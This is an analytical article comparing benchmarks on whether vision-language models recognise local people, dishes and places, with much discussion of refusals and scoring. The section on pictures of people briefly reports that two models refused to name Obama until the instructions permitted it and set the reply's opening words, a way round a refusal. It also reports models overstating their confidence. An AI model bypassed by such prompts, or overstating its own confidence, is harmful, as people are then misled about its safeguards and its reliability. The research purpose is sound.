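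Both leading models also helped build the test. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each picture supported its answer, and only questions that passed every check stayed in. This may have removed some questions that Gemini would have got wrong. GPT and Kimi models suggested additional subjects from outside China, and could have favoured ones they already knew. The study does not measure either effect.

The overall score also does not show how well a model knows China. Neither the paper nor the company's announcement gives separate results for Chinese subjects, although the test contains most of what is needed to compare local and international pictures. If the Chinese share is also 36% in the eight scored categories, a score of 47.4% could mean 60% on other subjects and 25% on Chinese ones (0.64 × 60 + 0.36 × 25 = 47.4), or 40% on other subjects and 61% on Chinese ones.

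#### Common and rare subjects

Moonshot AI's *Introducing WorldVQA* describes a split between common and rare subjects that should show how far scores fall as subjects become more obscure. The published tables don't give separate scores for the two groups. They divide the questions into easy, medium and hard by how many of the five models answered correctly, and give only the size of each difficulty level.

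Zhou and colleagues then tested whether hard questions concern rare subjects. They looked up how common each subject's name is in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a project that collects captioned web pictures for training. Easy subjects were mostly near the top of the frequency list and hard ones were further down, which supports the long-tail explanation.

A temple or television character may be rare in a worldwide collection of captions but familiar to most people in one country.

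Models also badly overestimated their accuracy when asked how confident they were, so their stated confidence gave little warning of likely errors. Gemini 3 Pro reported at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of its answers, but fewer than half were correct.

#### Newer models

In mid-2026, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* listed scores on a version of WorldVQA called "WorldVQA ForceAnswer". Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 39.1% and GPT-5.5 38.5%. The card does not explain the version, but its name suggests that models must answer every question.

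Forcing an answer can account for only a small part of the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 left 5.4% of the questions unanswered in the original test and got 29.5% of the others right. If it had done equally well on the unanswered questions, its score would have risen from 28.0% to about 29.6%, still 9 points below GPT-5.5. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached about 38%, close to the 39.1% of Opus 4.8. These comparisons are tentative because the newer version may also use different questions, for example by including people. The card lists no Gemini model, so it doesn't show whether the January leader has improved.

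Small models remain far behind. In November 2026, *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* reported that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 17.5% on 1,874 English questions from *WorldVQA*, and the 9-billion version scored 20.5%. These scores are close to those of older open models several times their size.

### Why country scores are hard to compare

When a test covers many countries, a higher score on one country's questions doesn't necessarily mean the model knows that country better. In the *CVQA* results, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 60.7% on the Brazilian questions and 40% on the Mongolian ones, both asked in English. With at least 200 questions in each group, the 21-point gap is too large to be chance, but it could come from the questions, because different people wrote the two sets.

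Romero and colleagues warn against comparing scores between countries, because contributors in some countries mostly asked what something is, while others asked questions that need deeper knowledge. For instance, unusually many of the Bengali questions from India begin with "how".

A model might answer 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, whichever country they are about. If 80% of country A's questions are easy, the model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. If only 20% of country B's are easy, it scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%. The gap is 24 points, although the model is equally accurate on both countries at each difficulty level.

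Researchers can correct for differences in the mix of questions between countries if they know which questions are hard. De Leon and colleagues did this for the building types in their Philippine test. The question categories in *CVQA* are known, but a "food" question can ask for the name of a national dish or for an ingredient that few people could identify. Nobody has measured how hard each question is for residents.

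A human baseline in every country would help most. If Brazilians scored 95% on the Brazilian questions and Mongolians scored 75% on theirs, much of the gap between a model's scores for the two countries would come from the questions. This would be expensive because each of the 30 countries would need its own group of residents, and the groups would have to be similar in age and education. Even *K-Viscuit*, which covers only one country, tested its human participants on just 50 questions.

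Using the same question for every country, as in the Country211 study, avoids differences between question writers, but the pictures still vary. A country whose photographs show many street signs is easier to identify than one represented mostly by beaches. Neighbouring countries that look alike are also harder to tell apart, however much a model has learned about them.

An average over all countries can also hide a poor score on one of them. On a test with the same number of questions for each of 30 countries, a model that scores 76% on 29 countries and 30% on the last one averages 74.5%, the same as a model that scores 74.5% on every country. If the uneven model improves by 20 points on its weak country, its average rises by only 0.7 points, which is less than the margin of error of a *CVQA* total.

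Overall scores also depend on how countries are weighted. *CVQA* has separate sets of at least 200 questions for Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau, so Indonesia counts for more in the total than Mongolia, which has one set. In the Country211 study, the overall figures equal the plain average of the 16 regions, so a region with few countries counts as much as one with many, and the 27.7% figure is not the share of all pictures that the models placed correctly.

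Comparing models on one country's questions avoids most of these problems, because every model is tested on the same pictures and wording. If one model scores 40% on the Mongolian questions and another scores 70%, the difference can't come from the question writers. But with 200 questions per country, two models scoring about 50% must differ by roughly 10 points for the gap to exceed the usual margin of error.

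## Experiments that separate seeing, naming and knowing

An accuracy score does not show which of the four kinds of failure caused a wrong answer, but a controlled experiment can help separate them. Researchers ask a model for the same fact twice, changing one thing in between, and compare the scores. They might replace the picture with the subject's name, add something misleading to the picture, or tell the model what the picture shows. Since nothing else changes, that change is the likely cause of any difference. De Leon and colleagues did this with the locations of Philippine heritage sites, and Peinl and Tischler did something similar with the German and scientific names of animals.

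### The same fact, by name and by picture

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built PopVQA, a set of 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They chose subjects with many page views, so the pictures are mostly international.

One experiment first had a model name the subject of each picture. For the subjects it named correctly, the model was then asked the same factual questions in two ways. One version gave the name, as in "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", and the other showed his photograph and asked about the subject of the image. Because the model had already named him from that photograph, a wrong answer to the picture version is unlikely to mean that it didn't recognise him.

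| Model | Subjects named | Correct, given the name (%) | Correct, given the picture (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3 | 27.6 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP image encoder | 660 | 37.7 | 20.1 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP image encoder | 844 | 37.8 | 21.6 | 16.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6 | 53.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 4.3 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B lost almost two fifths of its correct answers when given the picture instead of the name. All five models are open-weight and several generations old, so newer ones may lose less.

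Qwen2-VL's small loss is an average over subjects with very different results. It lost 12.5 points on celebrities and 1.5 on landmarks, but gained 16.8 on paintings, probably because seeing a painting helps a model guess facts about it. Without the paintings, its loss would be about 7 points. Pictures can give away answers in other categories too. For example, a French team shirt suggests that a footballer speaks French.

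The models failed to name the subject much more often than they failed to use the name. Qwen2-VL named about 20% of the subjects and LLaVA-1.5-7B about 6%, although all the subjects are popular. The losses in the table apply only to the subjects the models named. The German study found scores close to zero on pictures of local celebrities, so few recognised subjects would be left to test there.

### Where in the model the loss arises

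A language model processes its input in a series of steps called layers, of which LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32. The model keeps separate lists of numbers for the pieces of the picture and the words of the question. To answer a question about Robin Williams's wife from a picture of him, it must identify him, pass that information to the lists for the question, and then retrieve the fact. Cohen and colleagues suspect that identification takes up so many layers that too few remain for retrieval.

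To find out when the subject's identity moves from the picture to the question, they ran the model on two pictures, such as LeBron James and the Spotify logo, and asked it to name each subject. At a chosen layer, they replaced the model's numbers for one picture with those for the other and let it finish. After swaps at layer 14 or earlier, LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the swapped-in subject. From around layer 20 it mostly named the original one, so the information had already reached the question. That leaves about 12 layers for retrieving a fact. The change came at around layer 17 in one version of LLaVA-MORE and layer 24 in the other.

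When asked for a celebrity's spouse, parent or child, the models often answered with the celebrity's own name. This mistake fits the explanation that too few layers remained to recall the relative after the models had identified the celebrity.

However, the LLaVA-MORE models lost 18 points on subjects they could identify using only what the picture's lists contained in the first few layers, compared with 15 to 17 on subjects they identified later. If a shortage of layers were the whole problem, the loss should have been smaller on the subjects identified early. Cohen and colleagues suggest that even when the identity is available early, it reaches the question late. They tested this only by asking for names, not facts, and only on LLaVA-type models, so their account of the lost facts is plausible but not proven.

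*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a training experiment that rules out one other explanation, that the model never learned the fact. The researchers taught models to name people from pictures or written descriptions, and separately taught them each person's favourite number. Although the models had learned both steps, they often could not give the number when they saw only the picture or the description. Models that had learned the names from pictures did better and gave the right number for more than half of the pictures. This suggests that teaching a model to recognise a Slovak television presenter would not guarantee that it could answer questions about a photograph of her, even if it already knew the answers from text.

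### Asking "what is this?" and supplying the answer

Researchers can also start from the questions that models get wrong. *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,025 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and leaves out those that four leading models all answered correctly. For 569 of them, identifying the subject is only a step towards the answer. For instance, answering when the person in a picture was born involves a simpler question, who the person is. Cheng and colleagues asked three models the original question and the simpler one, then asked the original again with the answer to the simpler one as a hint.

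| Model | Original question (%) | "What is this?" (%) | Original question with hint (%) | Share of errors removed by the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 56.9 | 61.7 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.7 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 26 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55.4 | 55.7 | 70.0 | 33 |

The hint removed between an eighth and a third of the errors. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rest to missing background knowledge, which is probably right for many of them, because text-only models answered more than half of the questions from the hint alone. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 62.7% of the 569 questions with the hint, but only 3.7% of the full set without it. Three other text-only models answered between 51.5% and 55.0% with the hint. The models in the table, which also received the picture, did better than those three, so some questions may still depend on details in the picture.

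The hint helps a model that does not recognise the subject, but also one that recognises it and cannot retrieve the fact from a picture, as in PopVQA, so the overall gain does not separate the two failures. Checking each question separately would, but Cheng and colleagues published only totals. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* avoids the problem by checking recognition first.

The full set also has separate F-scores for Chinese and for European and American history and culture. An F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. ERNIE-VL, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 45.4 on the Chinese questions and 32.9 on the Western ones, while GPT-4o scored 29.6 and 37.5. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also a Chinese model, scored 30.3 and 45.2, so a developer's home country does not reliably predict which subjects its models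 do better on. The two groups contain different questions, and Cheng and colleagues did not break down the hint results by topic. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4o scored lower on the Chinese questions because it had more trouble recognising the subjects or because it had less information about them.

*ChineseSimpleVQA* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark from the same month, has two questions for each of 1,100 pictures, one about what the picture shows and one about a further fact. For a picture of the Munich Olympic Stadium, for instance, the second question is about the year it hosted the World Cup final. The pictures come mainly from the Chinese edition of Wikipedia's "Picture of the Day". Many show subjects from outside China, such as a Cambodian temple and a Polish museum's painting, so the benchmark is not a test of Chinese pictures, although its questions are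 in Chinese.

Without giving the models a hint, Gu and colleagues counted how often each model had correctly identified the subject in the factual questions it got wrong. For o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-VL-Max, fewer than half of these errors came from failed recognition, so the missing fact was the more common problem. Recognition was the larger problem for the other models compared.

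Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4o identified 77.5% of the subjects and answered 59.1% of the factual questions. Some open-weight models showed the opposite pattern, including Llama 3.2 90B, which identified 37.2% of the subjects but answered 46.2% of the factual questions. This is possible because a wrong identification can still lead to the right fact, as when a model mistakes one spider for another but names the correct biological order. A model that correctly says which country a local church is in has therefore not necessarily recognised the church.

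### A foreign flag beside a local dish

A photograph of a local subject often contains other clues to the country, such as a flag, a sign or a famous building in the background. Irawan and colleagues tested how much models rely on these clues by adding false ones. Their benchmark, ConfusedTourist, has 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. The models had to give each item's original name and country of origin.

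The researchers added a foreign flag, a foreign landmark or both. They either pasted a small picture into a corner, no more than a fifth of the photograph's width and height, or used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to redraw the scene so that the item appeared to be in the foreign country. The false country was sometimes near the real one and sometimes far away. In other pairs, the researchers matched items by how similar their descriptions were, such as Indonesian *lemper* and sushi, which are both rice dishes that cooks often wrap in leaves or seaweed.

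The paper reports results for 14 models, but four of these are GPT-5 with different reasoning and length settings, so only 11 are distinct. The table shows results for the original pictures and for versions with a nearby country's flag pasted into the corner.

| Model | Country correct, original (%) | Country correct, with flag (%) | Wrong countries that matched the flag (%) | Item name correct, original (%) | Item name correct, with flag (%) |
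|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7 | 49.8 | 75.5 | 56.4 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 34.1 | 81.6 | 65.8 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 91.7 | 57.2 | 40.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 31.4 | 85.4 | 49.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3 | 19.4 | 95.9 | 42.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9 | 8.1 | 94.3 | 32.9 | 19.9 |

The scores with flags appear to rest on about 211 pictures, so their margins of error are up to 7 points. The drops in the country column are far larger. Some of the wrong answers that matched the flag may have had other causes, because a model can confuse neighbouring countries without seeing a flag. Flags of distant countries had less effect. GPT-5's country score fell only from 66.7% to 64.5%, and a third of its errors matched the flag. Pasted landmarks lowered scores less than flags did.

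The models also got worse at naming the item, although the item had not changed. Gemini's written reasoning in one case suggests why. The researchers had added the flag of the Democratic Republic of the Congo to a picture of a garment, and Gemini inferred the country from the flag, then looked for the garment's Congolese name. A model that works this way can appear to recognise a dish when it has only inferred the country and picked a famous dish from there.

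This does not mean that most correct answers on other tests are such guesses. A flag is often good evidence, and a person who didn't know the dish might trust it too, but Irawan and colleagues did not test people. To measure how much a model gains from clues that point to the right country, researchers would have to remove those clues and retest it.

The redrawn pictures lowered scores more, but their results are harder to interpret. Pasting a landmark from a distant country into a corner hardly affected GPT-5's country score (66.4%), but the score fell to 53.1% when Gemini redrew the scene around the item. Only 16% of the wrong answers named the landmark's country, so at least 6 of the roughly 14 points lost came from other wrong answers, perhaps because the redrawing had changed the item itself. The researchers rated a sample of 130 redrawn pictures at 4.49 out of 5 for realism on average,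 with clothing the least realistic.

They also told a model to judge by the object and ignore its surroundings. This often helped, but not reliably, and in one case it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

### The same everyday fact, with a computer-generated picture

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers snacks, sports, family holidays and other parts of everyday life in 16 countries and regions. It turns each fact into three multiple-choice questions with four options each. The first asks for the item, as in "What is a common snack for preschool kids in West Java?" (jelly). The second asks where jelly is a common snack for preschool children. The third repeats the second but replaces the word "jelly" with "this snack" and a picture.

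The 12 models averaged 54.0% on the original questions, 52.0% on the reversed ones and 69.8% on the questions with pictures. GPT-4o scored 69.6%, 63.4% and 92.0%. Pictures raised the average by almost 18 points over the reversed questions, whereas they lowered scores in PopVQA.

Much of the gain probably comes from how Tan and colleagues made the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated all 4,916 from instructions that named both the item and the country, and the country is the answer to the picture question. The generator may have added typical clothes, buildings or landscapes that reveal the country. Tan and colleagues also think the pictures contain extra cultural clues.

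GPT-4o's results support this explanation. The published totals imply that it answered the picture question correctly in about 85% of the cases where it got the reversed text question wrong. In those cases, it picked the right country from the picture even though it apparently did not know the fact or could not use it.

For 100 of the facts, Tan and colleagues compared their generated pictures with real photographs found through web searches. Three models averaged 74.7% on the generated pictures and 76.3% on the photographs. The average was 55.0% on pictures from an older version of the generator, so the results depend heavily on which generator researchers use. The newer pictures are about as easy for these models as the photographs. This does not show that the models recognise the items, because the photographs may contain the same clues as the generated pictures. People who knew the item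 and country chose photographs that showed them clearly, so ordinary snapshots may be harder. Annotators judged 27 of a sample of 500 generated pictures unusable, including a generic landscape that was supposed to show Qabala, a destination in Azerbaijan. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how models handle ordinary photographs of Azerbaijan.

The text questions are better controlled, and they show how much the direction of a question matters. When the question named the country and asked for the item, the models averaged 64.9% on the United States and 49.5% on North Korea. When it named the item and asked for the country, they averaged 77.4% and 35.5%. The gap grew from 15 to 42 points although the facts were the same. Tan and colleagues suggest that models default to well-documented countries when unsure. Such guesses would raise the score for the United States and lower it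 for North Korea, just as answering "India" too often can inflate a model's score on Indian pictures.

The team also trained four models on the reversed text questions and tested them on picture questions about other facts. PaliGemma 2 improved from 52.7% to 92.6%. The training did not cover the tested facts, so the model had probably learned how to handle this type of question. Some of its earlier errors were therefore not caused by poor recognition or missing knowledge.

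### Which failures each experiment can detect

An experiment can detect a cause of failure only if it changes something that affects that cause. The table applies this rule to the four ways a model can fail on a local picture.

| Experiment | Subject not recognised | Name missing in the prompt language | Fact not known | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopVQA | Yes, by asking for the name first | Not separated from failed recognition | Yes, by asking in text | Not separated from failed recognition |
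| SimpleVQA, hint test | Partly, because the hint also helps models that recognise the subject | Not separated from failed recognition | Yes, if the model fails with the hint | No |
| ChineseSimpleVQA | Yes, by asking for the name separately | Not separated from failed recognition | Yes, if the model named the subject | Partly, as "not attempted" |
| ConfusedTourist | Only if a false clue causes it | No | No | No |
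| BLEnD-Vis | No, because clues can give away the country | No | Partly, in the text questions | No |

None of the five isolates cases where a model lacks the name only in the prompt language. SimpleVQA has different questions in Chinese and English. To detect this failure, researchers have to show the same picture and accept the name in more than one language, as Peinl and Tischler did with German animals. This matters more for local pictures than for international ones, because a model may know a Slovak cave or a Bangladeshi fish by only one of its names.

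Refusals are also hard to identify. *ChineseSimpleVQA* and the main results of *SimpleVQA* count unattempted answers separately, but these include replies in which the model lacked the knowledge to answer. PopVQA drops every subject that the model did not name, so it excludes celebrities whom the model recognises but declines to identify, along with those it does not recognise.

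## Pictures of people: recognition and refusal

A low score on celebrities can mean that a model never learned the faces or that it declines to name people.

### Models that know a name and withhold it

In July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 would not name Barack Obama in a photograph from his 2008 campaign, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL did. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had clearly learned his face, because both named him when the instructions permitted it and specified the opening words of the reply. Under the same instructions, they also named Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan and the four lead actors on a 2025 film poster. These pictures are too few to show how often this happens, but a model that scores zero on portraits may still recognize many of the people.

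At the time, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited users from compromising other people's privacy. Naming a presidential candidate at a campaign event hardly breaks these rules, so the refusals probably came from how the companies had trained their models.

*MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals without requiring models to know any celebrities. The researchers introduced a person to each model under a made-up label, using two photographs or a short description, and then asked questions such as whether that person appeared in a new picture. The most evasive of the 23 models gave evasive answers to 2,237 of 7,501 questions about people, or 30%. Of the commercial models, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude evaded some questions, while Google's Gemini models did not.

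The scores fit this pattern. Before any further conversation, the commercial models averaged 73.4% on recognising animals, against 69.2% for the open models. On recognising people, the commercial models averaged 68.9%, against 74.3% for the open models. Refusals would produce such a reversal, but only five of the models were commercial, and their scores varied widely.

Kim and colleagues probably undercounted evasive answers. They searched for typical refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Unknown". Claude 3.7 Sonnet often described the picture instead of openly declining, and they left those replies out. A celebrity test has the same problem with a reply such as "a woman with blond hair at a microphone", which is neither a wrong name nor an open refusal.

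### Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian portraits

In *CUS-QA*, Libovický and colleagues found that models often refused to answer questions about Czech and Slovak portraits, although the people in them were public figures. For Ukraine, models scored higher on portraits than on any other category of picture.

A model that refused to name anyone would have done badly on all three countries, so these refusals must depend on the person, the picture or the question. The models may have recognised more of the Ukrainians and declined when they were unsure. A model may also be more willing to name a hetman who ruled in 1918 than a living singer. Paintings and drawings make up 10% of the Ukrainian pictures, compared with 4% of the Czech and 2% of the Slovak ones, and twice as many of the Ukrainian questions concern history.

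Portraits make up 23% of the Czech pictures, 31% of the Slovak ones and 25% of the Ukrainian ones. These shares can be used to work out how much refusals could have lowered GPT-5's scores. If GPT-5 refused every portrait, its score on the other pictures would be its overall picture score divided by the share of pictures that are not portraits. For Czechia, that is 46.5 / 0.77, or about 60%.

| Country | GPT-5, all pictures (%) | GPT-5 without portraits, highest possible (%) | GPT-5, text questions (%) |
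|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 46.5 | 60 | 83.1 |
| Slovakia | 44.2 | 64 | 73.3 |
| Ukraine | 37.2 | 50 | 73.2 |

Refusing portraits could therefore explain at most 14 points of the 37-point gap between GPT-5's text and picture scores for Czechia, 20 of the 29 points for Slovakia and 12 of the 36 for Ukraine. The effect is smaller if GPT-5 named some of the people. The calculation assumes that portraits are equally common in both halves of the collection. Most of the Czech and Ukrainian gaps must have other causes, but refusals could account for much of the Slovak one.

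### Scoring a refusal

Suppose a model sees 100 portraits, refuses 40, names 12 people correctly and gives a wrong name for the other 48. Its accuracy is 12% over all the portraits and 20% over the 60 it attempted.

The 12% figure is the share of all photographs for which the model gives the right name. It is the fair figure for comparing products, because a refusal is no more useful than a wrong name to someone who wants to know who is pictured. The 20% figure is the share of the model's answers that are correct, which indicates how far a user can trust a name it gives. This figure should not stand alone, because a model can raise it by answering only the easiest questions. A model that attempts five of 100 portraits and gets four right scores 80% on its attempts and 4% overall.

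Neither figure is necessarily the share of people the model recognises. If it refuses at random, it would probably name about 20 of the 100 people correctly if it always answered. If it refuses only when it doesn't recognise the person, it recognises 12. If it recognises everyone it refused to name, it recognises 52. The number of refusals shows how wide this range is, and only a further test can narrow it.

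Moonshot AI's WorldVQA reports both figures and their harmonic mean, the F-score. In the example above, the F-score is 2 × 12 × 20 / (12 + 20), or 15%.

The gap between two models can depend on whether the score counts unanswered questions. GPT-5.2 seems to have improved on GPT-5.1's WorldVQA score mainly by answering more often. It answered 28.0% of all questions correctly, compared with 24.5% for GPT-5.1, which left 16.3% of the questions unanswered, three times as many as GPT-5.2. On the questions that each attempted, GPT-5.2 scored 29.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 29.3%.

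Those totals exclude the roughly 500 questions about people, 14% of the benchmark, because of refusals. If the makers had counted these questions and GPT-5.2 had refused them all, its score would have fallen from 28% to 24%. Leaving the category out makes the overall ranking fairer, but it also removes the pictures that showed the widest gap between local and international subjects in the German study. Moonshot AI gives separate F-scores on people for only six of its 16 models, and they range from 7.4 to 50.9.

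Researchers who use multiple-choice tests also have to decide how to score refusals. In *FaceXBench*, Narayan, VS and Patel (2025) asked 28 models 5,000 questions about faces, some of which involved identifying celebrities. If their program could not find a chosen option in a reply, they marked the question wrong. They considered picking an option at random for such replies but warned that this could mislead when content moderation had stopped the model from answering. With four options, random picks would give a model credit for about a quarter of the questions it refused.

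Refusals also affect the gap in recognition between local and international celebrities. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 portraits in each group, and names 48 of the international celebrities and 12 of the local ones. The gap is 36 points over all portraits but 60 points over those it attempted (80% against 20%). Refusing both groups equally often therefore makes the overall gap smaller. Refusals can create or widen the overall gap only if the model refuses local portraits more often.

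### Names that come from the scene

A model that names a person may be recognising the photograph rather than the face. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 36 models with edited versions of famous photographs, film stills and other well-known images. The paper is about detecting forgeries, but several of its tests show which current models name public figures.

In one test, they added a person at the edge of 116 famous scenes without changing the main figures. They then asked who was in the picture and counted how often a model named at least one main figure. In another, they replaced the famous person's face with an artificial one in 132 pictures and asked the same question. Finally, they showed the original face and its replacement separately, without the rest of the picture, and asked about each, "Is this [name]?" A model passed if it said yes to the original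 and no to the replacement. They ran this test on five models and 119 pairs of faces.

| Model | Named a main figure in a famous scene (%) | Named the person whose face was replaced (%) | Told the two separate faces apart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.2 | 68.2 | 68 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5 | 62.1 | 46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.5 | 47.7 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 | 56.0 | 38.6 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 37.1 | 18.9 | Not tested |
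| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.3 | 43.2 | 39 |

In the column for famous scenes, missing answers count as failures, which probably lowers the figures for GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.6-27B.

Gemini 3.8 Flash still named the famous person in about two thirds of the pictures that no longer showed that person's face, so it must have used the rest of the scene. In one picture, an artificial face replaces Harry Truman's as he holds the newspaper that wrongly announced his defeat. Kimi K3 listed Truman as the central figure, but when shown only the face, it said the person was not Truman.

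The same could happen with local celebrities. A model may recognize the set of a German television show and infer the presenter's name from it. Testing whether a model recognizes a face requires plain portraits or pictures with the background cropped out.

But plain portraits may also lead to more refusals. GPT-5.6 named a main figure in more than half of the famous scenes, yet it answered "no" to 112 of the 119 original faces when it saw them alone. Bao and colleagues treat these answers as refusals. Taken literally, they would suggest that GPT-5.6 recognises hardly any public figures.

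MiniMax-M3 may also be withholding names. On a larger set of 902 edited pictures, it reported recognising the picture or event 75% of the time, about as often as Kimi K2.6. But Kimi K2.6 named a main figure in 86% of the 116 scenes, compared with 37% for MiniMax-M3. This does not prove that MiniMax-M3 refuses, because it may have learned the events without the faces.

A model may answer yes to any name it is given, so Bao and colleagues checked the yes-or-no results by pairing each of 40 recognisable faces with the name of a different person of the same gender. Kimi K3 answered yes to 10% of the wrong names and 87.5% of the right ones, and Qwen3.6-27B answered yes to none of the wrong names and 82.5% of the right ones. Their answers therefore reflect the faces and not just a tendency to answer yes.

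The results show that models from different developers vary widely in how readily they name someone, even in photographs of world leaders and World Cup winners. Because all of these pictures are internationally famous, the results do not show how well the models know local people.

### Matching two photographs of a face

A model may also score low on local celebrities because it cannot tell their faces apart. Face-matching tests measure this ability by having the model judge whether two face photographs show the same person. The model does not need to have seen that person before, and it is not asked for a name that it might refuse to give.

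*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where a model wrongly matches two different people as often as it wrongly rejects two photographs of the same person. Guessing gives 50%. The researchers dropped one model because it gave only two different ratings.

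They used two collections, RFW and IJB-C. RFW has 6,000 pairs for each of four groups, labeled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. All eight remaining models did worst on the African faces. Qwen2-VL-7B had an error rate of 39.6% on them, 34.6% on Caucasian faces, 34.1% on Indian faces and 24.4% on Asian faces. On IJB-C, five of the eight models did worst on Caucasian faces. Differences between men and women, which the researchers could measure only on IJB-C, were at most 3.8 points.

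The group that fares worst differs between the two collections, so it would go too far to say that these models generally see one group's faces poorly. Overall error rates also differed, at 8.5% on IJB-C and 34.4% on RFW for Qwen2-VL-7B. IJB-C often supplies many pictures of each person, and averaging over them makes the judgement easier.

A high error rate on a country's celebrities would suggest that the model misses details that distinguish one face from another. A model with a low error rate might still be unable to name the celebrities, since it could correctly match two photographs of the politician Markus Söder without having learned who he is.

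A model can also be good at naming celebrities and poor at matching faces. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 93% of the international celebrities in the German study, but its error rate on RFW was 35%. It had probably seen enough captioned pictures of those celebrities to recognise them, even though it was poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. Its error rate on Caucasian faces was about 34%, close to its average, so the matching results give no reason to think that a special weakness with European faces caused the German gap. Öztürk and colleagues did not divide the groups by country, so they could not have detected a difference between German and American faces.

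### Could refusal explain the German celebrity gap?

Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 92 of the 99 international celebrities, so it had no blanket rule against naming people. With the same prompt, it named about 26 of the 153 German celebrities.

If refusals explained the whole gap, the model would have been right on 93% of the German portraits it attempted. Since it gave 26 correct answers, it would have attempted about 28 of the 153 German portraits and refused about 125, or 82%, compared with at most 7% of the international ones. For refusals to explain half the gap, it would still have had to refuse about 106 German portraits, or 69%.

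A model that declines when it is unsure could produce such a difference. Mistral Small 3.2 behaved this way in 2025. It named Obama, but when it saw a photograph of a man who was not famous, it replied that it could not identify people in images, as if it followed a general rule. The refusals to identify people in Czech and Slovak portraits could have the same cause. Llama 3.2 Vision, one of the models Libovický's team tested, named 85% of the international celebrities in the German study.

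If Qwen refused to name German celebrities because of low confidence, most of those refusals would be recognition failures. The 17% score would then be close to the share of German celebrities it could recognize well enough to name.

The gap could also arise if the model recognised the Germans but treated them as private people whom it should not name. It could have learned in training to make an exception only for the most famous people. The 17% would then understate how many of the Germans it knew.

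Without a count of refusals, the published scores cannot distinguish these two cases. The models are open-weight, so a follow-up would need only the 153 portraits. Researchers could count the refusals, then ask about each refused portrait twice, once with the right name and once with the name of a similar person. If Qwen said yes to "Is this Helene Fischer?" and no to the name of another German singer, it would have known her face when it refused. If it gave the same answer to both questions, the test would be inconclusive, because GPT-5.6 also said "no" to nearly every face it saw alone.

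## Training data, and attempts to close the gap

If Qwen2.5-VL-7B did fail to recognise most of the German celebrities, its training data is the most likely cause. Captioned pictures of local celebrities are rare on the web, and a developer who keeps only English captions discards many of those that exist. Researchers have tested both parts of this explanation.

### Accuracy and the number of training pictures

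*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 subjects appear in five large training collections. The subjects came from the labels and captions of 27 tests and included bird species, car models and foods. A training picture counted only if its caption contained the subject's name and an image-tagging program found the subject in the picture. The paper then compared the counts with the results of ten models that match pictures to text and 24 that generate pictures.

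Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures, so going from 100 pictures to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names a subject correctly 20% of the time after 100 pictures and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase. It would reach 30% on a Slovak presenter with 1,000 pictures and 60% on an American singer with a million. Halving that 30-point gap would take about 31,600 pictures of the presenter.

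Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million, and a model trained on the rest still did better on common subjects. Near copies of the test pictures in the training data are therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the trend. They also found that subjects rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others, even though their makers gathered and cleaned the pictures differently. Adding another web collection of the same kind is therefore unlikely to supply many of the missing local subjects.

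The study compares different subjects, few of which are specific people or buildings. It does not show how much a model would improve on a particular singer if a developer added pictures of her.

### Famous and little-known buildings

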